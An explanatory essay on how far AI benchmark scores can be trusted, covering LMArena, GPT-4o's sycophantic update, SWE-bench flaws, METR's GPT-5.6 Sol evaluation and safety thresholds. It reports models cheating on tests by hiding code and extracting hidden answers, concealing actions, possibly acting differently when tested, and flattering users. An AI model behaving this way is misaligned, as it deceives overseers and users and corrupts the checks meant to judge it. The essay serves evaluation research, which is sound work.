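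To see what a company gains this way, Singh and colleagues secretly entered the same small Cohere model twice. One copy scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models in between. LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the margins of error overlapped, so the difference was ordinary statistical noise. It was right, because each score had a margin of about 20 points, and two identical models would end up at least 17 points apart roughly a quarter of the time. But a company that can publish the better of two scores benefits from that noise, and a company that can choose from 27 scores benefits more.

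LMArena and Singh and colleagues disagree widely about the size of the benefit. Singh and colleagues put the gain at about 100 points from testing 10 variants in one passage and about 50 points from testing 20 in another, and both can't be right. LMArena objected that the original simulation just drew scores from bell curves with an arbitrary spread. The 50-point passage describes simulated votes instead, so the 100-point figure may be left over from an earlier version. LMArena's own simulation gave the best of 50 identical variants a gain of about 11 points after 3,000 votes, which amounts to winning about 51.6% of votes.

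The margins of error in Cohere's test suggest that the best of 27 identical variants would score about 22 points too high on average. That error is small relative to the score, but it could move a model up several places on a leaderboard where four models are within 17 points of each other.

LMArena says the advantage disappears as new votes come in, which is true but takes time. If the old votes still count, 3,000 new ones would only halve it. LMArena also promised that if a company had tested more than ten variants in parallel, LMArena would mark the score as provisional until 2,000 fresh votes had arrived. The rule is sensible, but companies announce their scores on launch day, before any fresh votes exist.

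LMArena's technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, makes the stronger argument that variants usually do differ and that helping a company find the best one is part of a benchmark's job. Singh and colleagues' second experiment partly supports this. They entered two versions of a larger Cohere model that had both done well in the company's own tests, and the scores were 38 points apart, more than chance usually produces. A company that picks the higher-scoring version gets a model that voters like better. Whether it is better in other ways depends on how closely voters' preferences match other measures of quality.

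Singh and colleagues have some evidence that training on a leaderboard's data can raise a model's score on that leaderboard's questions without improving it much at other tasks. They trained one model on a mixture with no leaderboard data and another on a mixture with 70%. On ArenaHard, a fixed test with questions from the leaderboard, the first model won 23.5% of its comparisons and the second won 49.9%, but the second did little better on other tasks. LMArena answered that ArenaHard has only 500 questions and uses an AI judge instead of human voters, so the experiment can't show how much a model would gain on the live leaderboard. This is a fair objection to the size of the effect, but it doesn't explain why the improvement mostly failed to carry over to other tasks.

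Singh and colleagues want LMArena to publish every variant's score permanently and limit companies to about three variants at a time. They also accuse it of telling only favoured companies about private testing, which LMArena denies. LMArena says its policy has been public since March 2024, any developer can submit variants if there is capacity, and it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere. Even if access was fair, a reader who doesn't know how many variants a company tried can't tell how much to subtract from the best variant's score.

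### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

Later the same month, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The rollout finished on 25 April, and three days later the company began to reverse it because the model had become sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the updated model flattered users, but also fuelled their anger, encouraged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT every week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

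OpenAI trains its models partly by having them write responses, rating the responses with several reward signals, and making highly rated ones more likely. The April update added a signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, and users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes this signal and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial separately, together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

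Before release, OpenAI's new version mostly did well on offline tests, which use prepared questions, and the small number of users who received it in a live comparison seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, though several were more concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but it had no release test for it, and the testers didn't explicitly flag it. OpenAI released the new version because of the good results, despite the testers' unease, and later called this the wrong decision.

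The live comparison tested the right product with real users, so it avoided most of the problems with laboratory tests. But OpenAI judges these comparisons partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it had just used the same kind of rating to train the update. A good result therefore showed that the training had worked, but it was weak evidence that users were better off. A parent might give the health assistant a thumbs-up for saying that a feverish baby is probably fine, and engineers who trained it on those clicks would see its ratings improve as it became more reassuring.

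OpenAI published its explanation within a week of the reversal and called it an early assessment. OpenAI didn't say how much the ratings contributed compared with the other changes, so the ratings may not have been the main cause. The lack of a sycophancy test was a separate failure, because a good test could have caught the problem whatever its cause.

OpenAI promised to add a sycophancy test to its release process and to let problems with a model's behaviour block a launch even when the numbers look good. It also said it would give more weight to hands-on testing and sometimes let volunteers try a model early. These changes should help, but if engineers start to train models on the new test, OpenAI will need a different one to judge those models.

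### SWE-bench, from research to safety

SWE-bench began as a research benchmark, which Carlos Jimenez and colleagues released in 2023. They built it from bug reports and feature requests that programmers had already resolved in 12 open-source Python projects. A model gets one report or request, along with the code from before it was resolved, and has to write a patch (a set of changes to the code). Automated tests that the model can't see then check whether the patch solves the problem without breaking anything else.

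Many of the tests were unfair. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes one that required a patch to produce an exact warning message that the issue report never mentioned. To create the new version, OpenAI worked with the benchmark's creators and hired 93 software developers to check 1,699 tasks. Three developers reviewed each task, and OpenAI dropped it if even one found a serious flaw. This removed 68.3% of the tasks, and OpenAI selected 500 of the remainder. GPT-4o solved 33.2% of the tasks in the new set, compared with 16% in the original.

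OpenAI did this partly for safety reasons. Its Preparedness Framework, which sets out how the company handles dangerous capabilities, had a risk category for models that act autonomously. The ability to complete software tasks without help was a key part of that category's Medium level, and SWE-bench was one of several tests for it. OpenAI worried that unfair tests would make models look less capable than they were. It also warned that models had probably seen some of the tasks in training, since the code was public, and that the benchmark covered only a small part of the risk.

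Researchers, customers and safety staff all used the same SWE-bench Verified scores. OpenAI's safety report on its o1 model included a score of 40.9% alongside tests of whether the model could acquire resources by itself. Companies also used the benchmark in their marketing. Anthropic and OpenAI regularly cited their results to show progress, according to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*.

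OpenAI withdrew its support for SWE-bench Verified in February 2026. By then the best score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and the company wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models' limits or to the tasks. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports a review of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in at least 59.4% of the tasks. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. One required a function named "get_annotation", a name that the task description never gave. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description didn't mention.

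The 59.4% applies only to the 138 difficult tasks. That is about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark's 500. Epoch AI, a research organisation, had estimated that only 5 to 10% of the tasks were flawed, but its *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

OpenAI also found that models had memorised parts of the benchmark. It had GPT-5 question three other models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about the tasks. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for at least some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced both for one task when given only the task's ID. OpenAI had first become suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI's staff considered almost impossible. In one case, the model's written reasoning mentioned a later release of the software that added the exact setting the hidden tests required.

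Suppose a model solves 90% of the 418 tasks in which the audit found no flaw and none of the 82 flawed ones, for a score of about 75%. If it also remembers enough to pass 31 of the flawed tasks, it scores about 81%. This six-point rise is as large as the industry's progress over the previous half-year, but the model is no better at programming. Apart from the 31 and the 82, these figures are invented, and nobody has shown that the real increase happened this way.

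### Whether maintainers would accept the code

A patch can pass fair tests and still be unacceptable to a project's maintainers, the people who decide which changes to add. For *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, asked four maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified to review 296 AI-written patches. They also reviewed 47 patches by human programmers that the projects had accepted years before, and didn't know whether a person or a model had written each patch.

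The maintainers approved 68% of the human patches, so their standards were stricter than the original reviewers' or varied. METR adjusted for this by dividing each model's approval rate by 68%, so a model with a 34% approval rate would score 50%. Even after this adjustment, the scores were 24 points below the automated ones on average, and maintainers would have rejected about half of the patches that passed the tests. Without the adjustment, the average gap in scores was 35 points.

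Some of the rejected patches only had poor style, but others broke other parts of the program or didn't fix the original problem. METR doesn't claim that the models were incapable of better work. The models had one attempt, whereas human programmers usually revise a patch after a reviewer comments on it. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, and current models may do better.

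METR and OpenAI assessed the fairness of the tests differently, so their results can both be right even though they seem to conflict. In METR's study, maintainers reviewed patches that had failed and found only 1 task out of 27 in which the tests had rejected acceptable work. OpenAI chose tasks that a strong model kept failing, where unfair tests should be most common, and its reviewers asked whether a test could reject a correct solution. METR asked whether a test had rejected a particular patch that a maintainer would accept, which can miss unfair tests because a patch that fails one may be bad anyway. With only 27 tasks, the true rate in METR's study could also be as high as about 19%.

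METR mostly studied Anthropic's models because they had led SWE-bench Verified for most of its history. Their lead also gave OpenAI a commercial reason to find fault with the benchmark, though OpenAI published examples that anyone can check against the code.

### Separating optimisation from faulty tests

OpenAI had recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reported that about 30% of the tasks were broken and retracted the recommendation. A review by AI agents with a final human check found 200 broken tasks, and a separate review by software engineers found 249. As in the older benchmark, some tests were too strict and some descriptions were vague or misleading. Other tests were too lax and passed incomplete solutions.

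The table sorts the problems in both benchmarks by what caused them:

| Problem | Effect on the score | Cause |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tests demand details that the description leaves out | Too low, unless the model guesses or remembers the details | Faulty tests |
| Tests miss an incomplete solution | Too high | Faulty tests |
| Tests ignore whether the code is good enough to keep | Too high as a measure of useful work | A marking scheme that was too narrow for this use |
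| Models saw the tasks or solutions in training | Too high | Training on public code, whether or not the developer meant to include the tasks |
| Models look up the solution in a project's history | Too high | A loophole in the test that the models used |

The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped SWE-bench Pro after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' records.

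The best model scored 80.3% on SWE-bench Pro, which lax tests alone can't explain. In both reviews, roughly a quarter of the tasks had faults other than lax tests. A model that failed all of these and passed everything else would have scored about 75 to 77%. The best model must therefore have passed some tasks that gave it too little information or the wrong information. The score doesn't show whether it guessed what the tests required from the surrounding code, which is a useful skill in a programmer, or remembered or copied the answer. OpenAI did find less memorisation in SWE-bench Pro than in SWE-bench Verified, and no model reproduced a complete fix.

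METR's study gives only weak evidence that optimisation widened the gap between automated scores and maintainers' judgements. If developers had increasingly tuned their models to pass the tests, the gap should have grown over time. It grew by about 10 points a year, but with a standard error of 5.5, and the trend mostly disappeared when METR looked only at models that had been the best at their release. Most of the gap probably exists because the tests never measured code quality, so passing them would have been poor evidence of acceptable code even if no developer had tried to raise the score.

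Memorised answers and faulty tests need different remedies. New tasks get rid of memorised answers, but OpenAI's replacement benchmark repeated many of the old faults despite its new tasks, because it also took its tests from code changes that programmers had written for one another. Fixing the tests, in turn, would not stop models from memorising answers. A customer who overestimates a model because of a memorised answer may waste some money. For OpenAI's safety staff, who were using the benchmark to look for dangerous autonomy, an overly strict test is the more serious fault because it makes a capable model look weak.

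## Capability scores used as evidence of safety

OpenAI's safety staff wanted SWE-bench to provide evidence of what a model could not do, which customers rarely need. When a model fixes a bug without cheating, it shows that it can fix bugs of that kind. A development score adds up these successes, so it sets a lower limit on the model's ability. Failures are harder to interpret because they can result from poor tools, a confusing prompt or a lack of ability. To show that a model is below a safety threshold, a developer needs an upper limit on its ability, so it has to rule out the other causes of failure.

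A model's capability can be far above the lower limit that a score establishes. OpenAI nearly tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the ARC-AGI-3 games by changing two settings in the harness, without changing the model. The earlier score was correct as a lower limit, but a risk assessor who took it for an upper limit would have badly underestimated what the model could do.

### From a low score to a finding of safety

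Barnett and Thiergart (2024) set out the reasoning behind these findings in *Declare and Justify*. Evaluators list the ways a model could cause serious harm. For each one, they design proxy tasks, which are simpler or safer stand-ins for the dangerous task, and try to get the model to do them. If it succeeds, the developer delays the release or pauses training until it has dealt with the risk. If it fails, the developer concludes that the model probably lacks the dangerous ability and goes ahead.

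A low capability score shows that a model is safe only if the evaluators thought of every important route to harm. It must also be impossible for a model to do the dangerous task without being able to do the proxy task used in the test. Suppose evaluators test whether a model can write software that breaks into a company's server. A model that fails might still get in by persuading an employee to reveal a password, which the test would miss. Finally, the evaluators must have elicited the model's best performance.

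Barnett and Thiergart think developers might be able to justify these assumptions for misuse by people. Evaluators can study how criminals work, and the developer can give evaluators advantages that criminals don't have, such as a version of the model without safety training and permission to train it further. The assumptions are much harder to justify for harm a model might cause on its own, because it could find routes that no human would think of. A model may also detect that it is being tested and behave differently, so even careful elicitation can produce a result that is too low.

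Forecasts about future models need further assumptions. Developers often test for a precursor, an ability they expect to appear before the dangerous one, and plan to stop when they see it. This works only if the precursor comes first, and early enough for a test to detect it. Barnett and Thiergart argue that nobody can currently show that either condition holds.

They want regulators to make developers publish and justify their assumptions, with outside experts reviewing the justifications, and to halt development if they are inadequate. For high-risk systems, they say the assumptions should hold with very high probability. To see why this matters, suppose evaluators think there is a 20% chance that a model is dangerous, and that a harmless model would always fail their proxy tasks. If a dangerous model would fail them 10% of the time, a failure lowers the chance of danger to 0.02/0.82, or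 about 2%. If weak elicitation would make a dangerous model fail half the time, the chance falls only to 0.10/0.90, or about 11%. The model's score is the same in both cases, so a regulator also needs to know how often the tests would miss a dangerous model.

### METR's three readings of GPT-5.6 Sol

An evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol published in June (METR, 2026) shows how far apart a lower limit and an upper limit can be. METR measures a model's 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. OpenAI gave METR access to the finished model, a "railfree" version, and the model's unedited reasoning.

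Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested in the same harness, or at least METR caught it more often. In one task it hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the tests it had to pass. In another it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

| How METR treated the cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
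| --- | --- | --- |
| As failures, its standard method | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

An invented example shows how much the time horizon depends on how METR scores cheating. Suppose Sol attempts ten tasks that would each take an engineer 40 hours. It solves three honestly, fails three and cheats on four. If METR counts the cheating runs as failures, Sol's success rate is 30% and its time horizon is shorter than 40 hours. If METR discards those runs, Sol has solved three tasks out of six, and its horizon is about 40 hours. If METR counts them as successes, the rate is 70% and the horizon is longer than 40 hours.

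A buyer should use the first reading, because if the model passes the tests by looking up the answers, she doesn't have a working program. This reading also reflects the model's tendency to cheat, which she will get along with its skills. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that the first reading puts Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from February 2026. Even this may overstate Sol's ability, since METR can only mark cheating as failure when it notices it. METR believes the wording of a task affects how often a model cheats, so her own results could be better or worse.

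A risk assessor wants to know what Sol could do if it worked honestly, perhaps after someone had trained it to stop cheating. The first reading is too low if Sol could have done the work properly in the cases where it took a shortcut. The third reading errs in the other direction because it includes work that Sol never did, but that is the safer mistake for an upper limit. Some of the cheating also took real skill, and an assessor who worries about models getting around restrictions should count that skill as an ability. She should therefore start from the highest reading and look for good reasons to lower it.

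METR considers none of the three numbers a robust measurement. The first depends on how well METR detects cheating and on its choice to count cheating as failure. The second discards the cheating runs, which leaves no data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model, so its interval stretches from under two working days to more than five years of full-time work. The third, 270 hours, is far beyond the lengths that METR's tasks can reliably measure.

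So METR based its judgement of risk on results OpenAI had shared from other benchmarks and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. It concluded that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models at software and research. It therefore didn't believe that Sol could fully automate AI research or that it met OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement.

METR estimated a horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes for an earlier model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, with an interval of 75 to 350 minutes. The top of that range was under six hours, so the measurement supported a finding of low risk. METR's finding on Sol may well be right, but it relies on a trend and on scores from the company under assessment. A trend is a sensible guide to an ordinary new model, but it is much less useful for detecting a model far ahead of the trend, which is one of the main reasons to run a safety test.

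OpenAI's communications and legal staff also had to approve METR's post. METR says that the review was for confidential information and did not change the post's conclusions, but it warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

METR was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had noticed incidents in which the model Sol cheated or concealed what it had done, and had told METR about them. METR thinks OpenAI would probably notice something worse too. If a later model seems to misbehave much less, METR could become more worried, because the model may have learned to avoid detection. An outsider who sees only a fall in recorded incidents can't tell whether the model has improved.

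### From biology questions to laboratory work

Even perfect elicitation gives an upper limit on a model's performance only for the tasks in the test, and evaluators still have to show how those tasks relate to harm. Researchers have the best chance of checking that connection in biology, because they can safely watch people do some of the real work.

LAB-Bench is a set of more than 2,400 multiple-choice questions released in 2024 by FutureHouse, a research organisation developing AI tools for scientists. FutureHouse wanted to measure how well models could help with everyday biology research, such as reading papers and planning experiments. One part, ProtocolQA, asks how to correct a faulty laboratory procedure. AI developers later used LAB-Bench results in their assessments of biological weapons risk. A low ProtocolQA score could be reassuring if a model that can't correct a written procedure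 also couldn't help a beginner in a laboratory. A high score removes that reassurance without showing that the model could help a beginner.

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) describe a randomised trial with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use language models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet without them. They chose models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, partly for their high scores on ProtocolQA and similar tests. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

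The main outcome was completing the three core tasks. Four participants with language models did so (5.2%), compared with five without (6.6%). Nine successes are too few to support much of a conclusion. The 95% interval for the ratio between the two rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so if the true rate without language models is 6.6%, the rate with them could be anywhere from about 1.6% to 17%.

Hong and colleagues planned the trial expecting success rates of 18.8% without language models and 40.4% with them. The actual rates were far lower, and they calculate that at those rates the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

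The other results suggest that the models helped a little. In the cell culture task, 68.8% of participants with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without, a difference that just missed statistical significance. Participants with models also got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in a Bayesian model, which lets data from one task inform the estimates for the others. They estimated that language models multiply the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. This is the best estimate available from the trial, but it relies partly on the tasks that many people completed, so it may be a poor guide to the harder ones.

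The effect, whatever its exact size, was much smaller than one might expect from high benchmark scores. Beginners may not know what to ask or when an answer is wrong, much like the participants in the medical trial by Bean and colleagues. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, probably because some laboratory skills are easier to learn by watching. The users weren't the only problem, because the models often gave wrong DNA sequences for the cloning task.

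A developer can't use the trial to show that its models are safe. The participants had four hours of training in using language models, and 40% of those with access to the models never uploaded an image for help. People with more practice might get more out of the same models, so the trial also has an elicitation problem. Someone with a year of laboratory experience might also benefit more than a beginner. But the participants had a fully equipped laboratory and didn't have to obtain materials or complete a whole project, so their success rates don't estimate what an attacker would achieve.

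The trial doesn't cover models released in 2026 either. Participants started with models such as o3 and Claude Opus 4, and GPT-5 became available only on day 28 of 39. Hong and colleagues say their results may not be suitable as a worst-case estimate. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by AI developers, was one of two funders. Both funders were consulted on parts of the design but had no authority over it.

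Researchers can't responsibly test for loss of control by letting a dangerous model try to escape. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) rated 19 studies of abilities and tendencies such as strategic deception and autonomous replication. None was rated highly for whether its findings would hold in real use. Uuk and colleagues call loss of control "weakly plausible", meaning that the evidence for it has serious gaps, not that it is unlikely. Most of the gaps come from artificial test conditions, so they give a developer no grounds for claiming that its models are safe. The ratings cover models only up to mid-2025 and partly reflect the researchers' judgement.

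### How Anthropic judged Claude Opus 5.5

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 (22 September 2026), a report on the model's abilities and risks, contains a finding of the kind Barnett and Thiergart describe. Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 concerns help with making known weapons, and CB-2 concerns help with making new ones. Anthropic treats Opus 5.5 as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2.

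Anthropic based its decision to place Opus 5.5 below CB-2 partly on scores and partly on judgement. On its evaluations, Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Claude Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic had released three weeks earlier and also placed below CB-2. Anthropic had found weaknesses in Mythos 5.1 that it considered disqualifying for CB-2, and Opus 5.5 did not improve on several of them. Anthropic concludes that these weaknesses limit Opus 5.5's ability to replace scarce human experts.

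The comparison uses Opus 5.5's similarity to Mythos 5.1 to set an upper limit on its capability. This is legitimate if Mythos 5.1 is below CB-2 and Opus 5.5 is no better at whatever matters for new weapons. The persistent weaknesses are better evidence for the second condition than the similar overall scores, because a model could match another on average and still be much stronger at the one thing the other lacked. But if only "several" weaknesses persist, Opus 5.5 may have improved on the others. Any doubt about whether Mythos 5.1 is below CB-2 also applies to Opus 5.5, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 presents that finding with some uncertainty.

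Repeated comparisons can also hide a large change. If each new model is 5% more capable than the last, every comparison will show a small difference, but the total increase after ten models is 63%. A developer that relies on comparisons therefore needs to check its models against the threshold itself from time to time.

Anthropic also uses internal measures to assess AI research ability. It says that Opus 5.5 is at or slightly above the level of Mythos 5.1 but far from replacing Anthropic's researchers and engineers. On these measures, Anthropic found no sustained doubling in the pace of development that it could attribute to AI. The pace of development is closer to the outcome Anthropic is worried about than any set of test questions. But a sustained change takes time to observe, so this measure is probably more informative about models that staff have used for months than about one awaiting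 release. External testing was consistent with Anthropic's conclusion, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) lists METR and Frontier Design among the outside evaluators.

In *Claude Opus 5*, a review of an earlier system card, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complained that Anthropic's autonomy tests were "fully saturated" and that the company was "going on vibes". A test is saturated when models get nearly everything right. Such a test can't show the upper limit of a model's ability, because testers find that limit only when the model fails. Anthropic then has to rely on judgement, which may be good but is harder for outsiders to check.

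In *Claude Opus 4.8*, Mowshowitz also complains that Anthropic changed its description of the threshold for new weapons. The threshold used to cover significant help to attackers in general, but now a model must substitute for scarce expertise to reach it. He is right that this makes the threshold harder to reach. A model with the same scores could have crossed the old threshold but not the new one, so anyone comparing findings from different dates has to compare the definitions too.

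Anthropic acknowledges some of these limits. The system card concludes that the risk of catastrophic misalignment is low, based on Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026). That report lists as limitations that models might have stronger covert capabilities than Anthropic believes, and that relevant abilities might change suddenly as models grow. Anthropic also released Opus 5.5 with the same expanded biological safeguards as Fable 5.1, the public version of Mythos 5.1. Those safeguards still offer some protection if the CB-2 finding is wrong, so the release doesn't depend entirely on the upper limit.

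Showing that a model has crossed a capability threshold takes less evidence than showing that it has not, because a demonstration is enough. OpenAI counts a model as Critical for cybersecurity if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help. In August 2026, OpenAI said that, based on test results and expert assessments, it could not rule out this level for GPT-6 Astra. It strengthened its safeguards without waiting for proof that the model was dangerous. By the time OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) appeared on 3 September, the company had concluded that Astra did meet the threshold.

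### Safety scores that follow capability

Developers also report what they describe as safety scores, such as scores for truthfulness or moral understanding. A model may score higher on these just by being more capable. The scores seem to avoid the problem of upper limits because a higher score is supposed to mean a safer model.

In *Safetywashing* (July 2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues measured how closely scores on safety benchmarks track general capability. They took 12 ordinary benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning and calculated the single scale that best separated the models, which accounted for about 71% of the variation in chat models' scores. Each model's position on that scale was its capability score. They then calculated the correlation between the models' ranking on each safety benchmark and their ranking by capability. A negative correlation means that more capable models tended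 to look less safe.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups alike in decisions | 0.33 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harm in text adventure games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating a user's preferred answer | −0.67 |

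The capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.68 with one another, so the top three safety benchmarks tracked capability at least as closely as capability benchmarks typically track each other. Ren and colleagues call presenting capability gains as safety progress "safetywashing". They don't claim that every safety benchmark has this problem. They also say that a low correlation with capability doesn't prove a benchmark is good, since a test of nothing in particular would also have a low correlation.

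One example from Ren and colleagues, the Brier score, closely fits the idea of migration. It measures how far a model's stated confidence is from the truth, and lower is better. Researchers often use it to compare ways of making one model's confidence more accurate. Suppose one model is right 90% of the time and always gives 90% confidence, while another is right 60% of the time and always gives 60%. Both models' confidence matches their accuracy exactly, but in a simple version of the measure the first scores 0.09 and the second 0.24, because the first is right more often. Across language models, Ren and colleagues found a correlation of 0.96 between Brier scores and accuracy. The Brier score therefore works for comparing methods on one model, but becomes mostly a test of knowledge when someone uses it to compare different models.

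Developers sometimes present capability scores as evidence of safety even when a benchmark's creators have warned against it. BBQ, a test of social bias, includes questions with too little information to answer and versions with the missing information filled in. The completed versions mainly provide a contrast for the others, and their scores have a correlation of 0.77 with capability. Ren and colleagues report that Google DeepMind still presented results on the completed versions as a safety metric.

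The cause of a high score doesn't matter to a buyer who only wants a truthful model, as a defender of these benchmarks could point out. If a more capable model repeats fewer falsehoods, people who rely on it will believe fewer. But the cause matters to a risk assessor, because greater capability may also make a model more useful to an attacker, so its truthfulness score and its danger can rise together. It also matters to a developer who cites the score as proof that its safety research worked, because a larger model might have scored just as well without that research.

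The correlations come from 26 chat models available in 2024, and training has changed since then. A developer that cites a safety score today would have to repeat the calculation with current models, which takes little work if it already has their benchmark results.

### Good behaviour in a model and in a product

Even a safety score unrelated to capability may not describe the product people use. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, May 2026) makes this argument about alignment, meaning how well a system does what people want and intend. The paper expresses a product's behaviour as B = f(M, S, C), where M is the model, S is the software around it and C is the setting, including its users and whoever supervises it. In the paper's hypothetical example, two clinics use the same model. One passes on the model's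 first answer about a drug interaction, and the other makes the model ask about allergies and current medicines before it answers. A test of the model alone would give both clinics the same score, although the second gives its patients safer advice.

Vishwarupe and colleagues had two outside coders examine 16 benchmarks for eight features that matter in use. None of the benchmarks measured whether a model helps users check its answers, for example by pointing out uncertainty or giving sources. Only one of the 11 in the main group gave even partial credit for letting users steer how the model works. The coders agreed closely, but they relied on the benchmarks' documentation of what was scored and didn't test any models. The researchers picked the benchmarks for their influence and relevance, so the audit can't show that no such test exists.

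Their second study tested three leading models with four sets of instructions. Coders rated 180 transcripts without knowing which instructions the model had received. One set, which told the model to help users check its answers, raised one model's rating for doing so to the maximum but had no measurable effect on another's. A company therefore can't test a set of instructions on one model, switch to a cheaper model and assume the instructions will still work.

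This argument is weaker for upper limits on ability. If testers remove a model's safeguards, give it better tools than any customer will have, and still can't get it to do something dangerous, that is evidence that every product with weaker tools can't do it either. Evidence of good behaviour doesn't carry over in the same way, because a model that behaves well with one set of tools may behave badly with another set that is no more powerful.

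Opus 5.5's safety results varied with the test. Anthropic reports that the model got the best scores of any model so far on its automated behavioural audit, which covers thousands of simulated scenarios. But when Anthropic tested it as an agent without the product's extra safeguards, it refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison. Both results can be right, but a company planning to use Opus 5.5 as an agent would learn more from the second. It would still need to test the model with the safeguards switched on.

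OpenAI tested Astra in a simulation based on more than 54,000 of its internal coding tasks, and Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as Sol. Six days after publishing the system card, OpenAI added that an absence of observed failures does not establish that a model is reliable across settings. The comparison gives OpenAI a reason to prefer Astra to Sol for coding work like its own. A hospital or bank that gives Astra access to its records would need to measure how often the model misbehaves in that setting.

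## Scores carried into courts, banking rules and AI regulation

A hospital that has doubts about Astra can test it on a few hundred old records. People who make public decisions can rarely run such a test. A judge sentences a defendant once and never learns what a different sentence would have done, and a regulator often has to write rules for products that don't exist yet.

Public officials also have to defend their decisions to the people harmed by them. An engineer can act on a score that only she understands, but a defendant or a bank may demand to know how a score was produced and argue that it is wrong. They need access to the system to do that, and sellers don't always allow it. *The Law of Evaluation* (Ho, Martin and Tagal, 2026) describes an AI start-up that offered its software to a prominent law school under a licence forbidding any "test or review" of it. The school negotiated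 the clause away at the last minute.

When a rule makes money or permission depend on a number, companies have a reason to change the number and will tend to do so in the cheapest way, so Goodhart's law applies to public rules too.

### COMPAS and State v. Loomis

The company Northpointe designed COMPAS to help corrections departments place offenders, supervise them and plan their treatment. The tool uses a person's criminal file and an interview to score three risks from 1 to 10: reoffending before trial, reoffending in general and violent reoffending. A probation officer might respond to a high score with more frequent meetings or drug treatment, so a person whose score is wrongly high goes to some meetings he didn't need.

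Wisconsin later began including the same scores in the reports that judges read before sentencing. Prosecutors said Eric Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. All three of his COMPAS scores were high. The report included a warning that the scores were not meant to determine the severity of a sentence or whether someone goes to prison. The prosecutor asked the judge to use them anyway, and the judge cited them, along with the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's record, when he ruled out probation. Loomis got six years in prison and five years of supervision.

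Nobody had checked whether COMPAS scores predicted reoffending in Wisconsin. Northpointe treated its formula as a trade secret, so Loomis couldn't find out how it weighed his answers. A 2007 review for California's prisons found no sound evidence that COMPAS predicted reoffending there. A second review in 2010 found that the general scale met the usual standard of accuracy but the violence scale did not. ProPublica, a news organisation, had found that the tool wrongly labelled Black defendants high-risk far more often than white defendants in one Florida county, but Northpointe disputed this.

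A COMPAS score also ranks a person's risk against a comparison group, so it doesn't give the probability that the person will reoffend. If people who score 8 or more reoffended at a rate of 60% in the national sample but 40% in Wisconsin, the judge would see the same bar chart in both cases.

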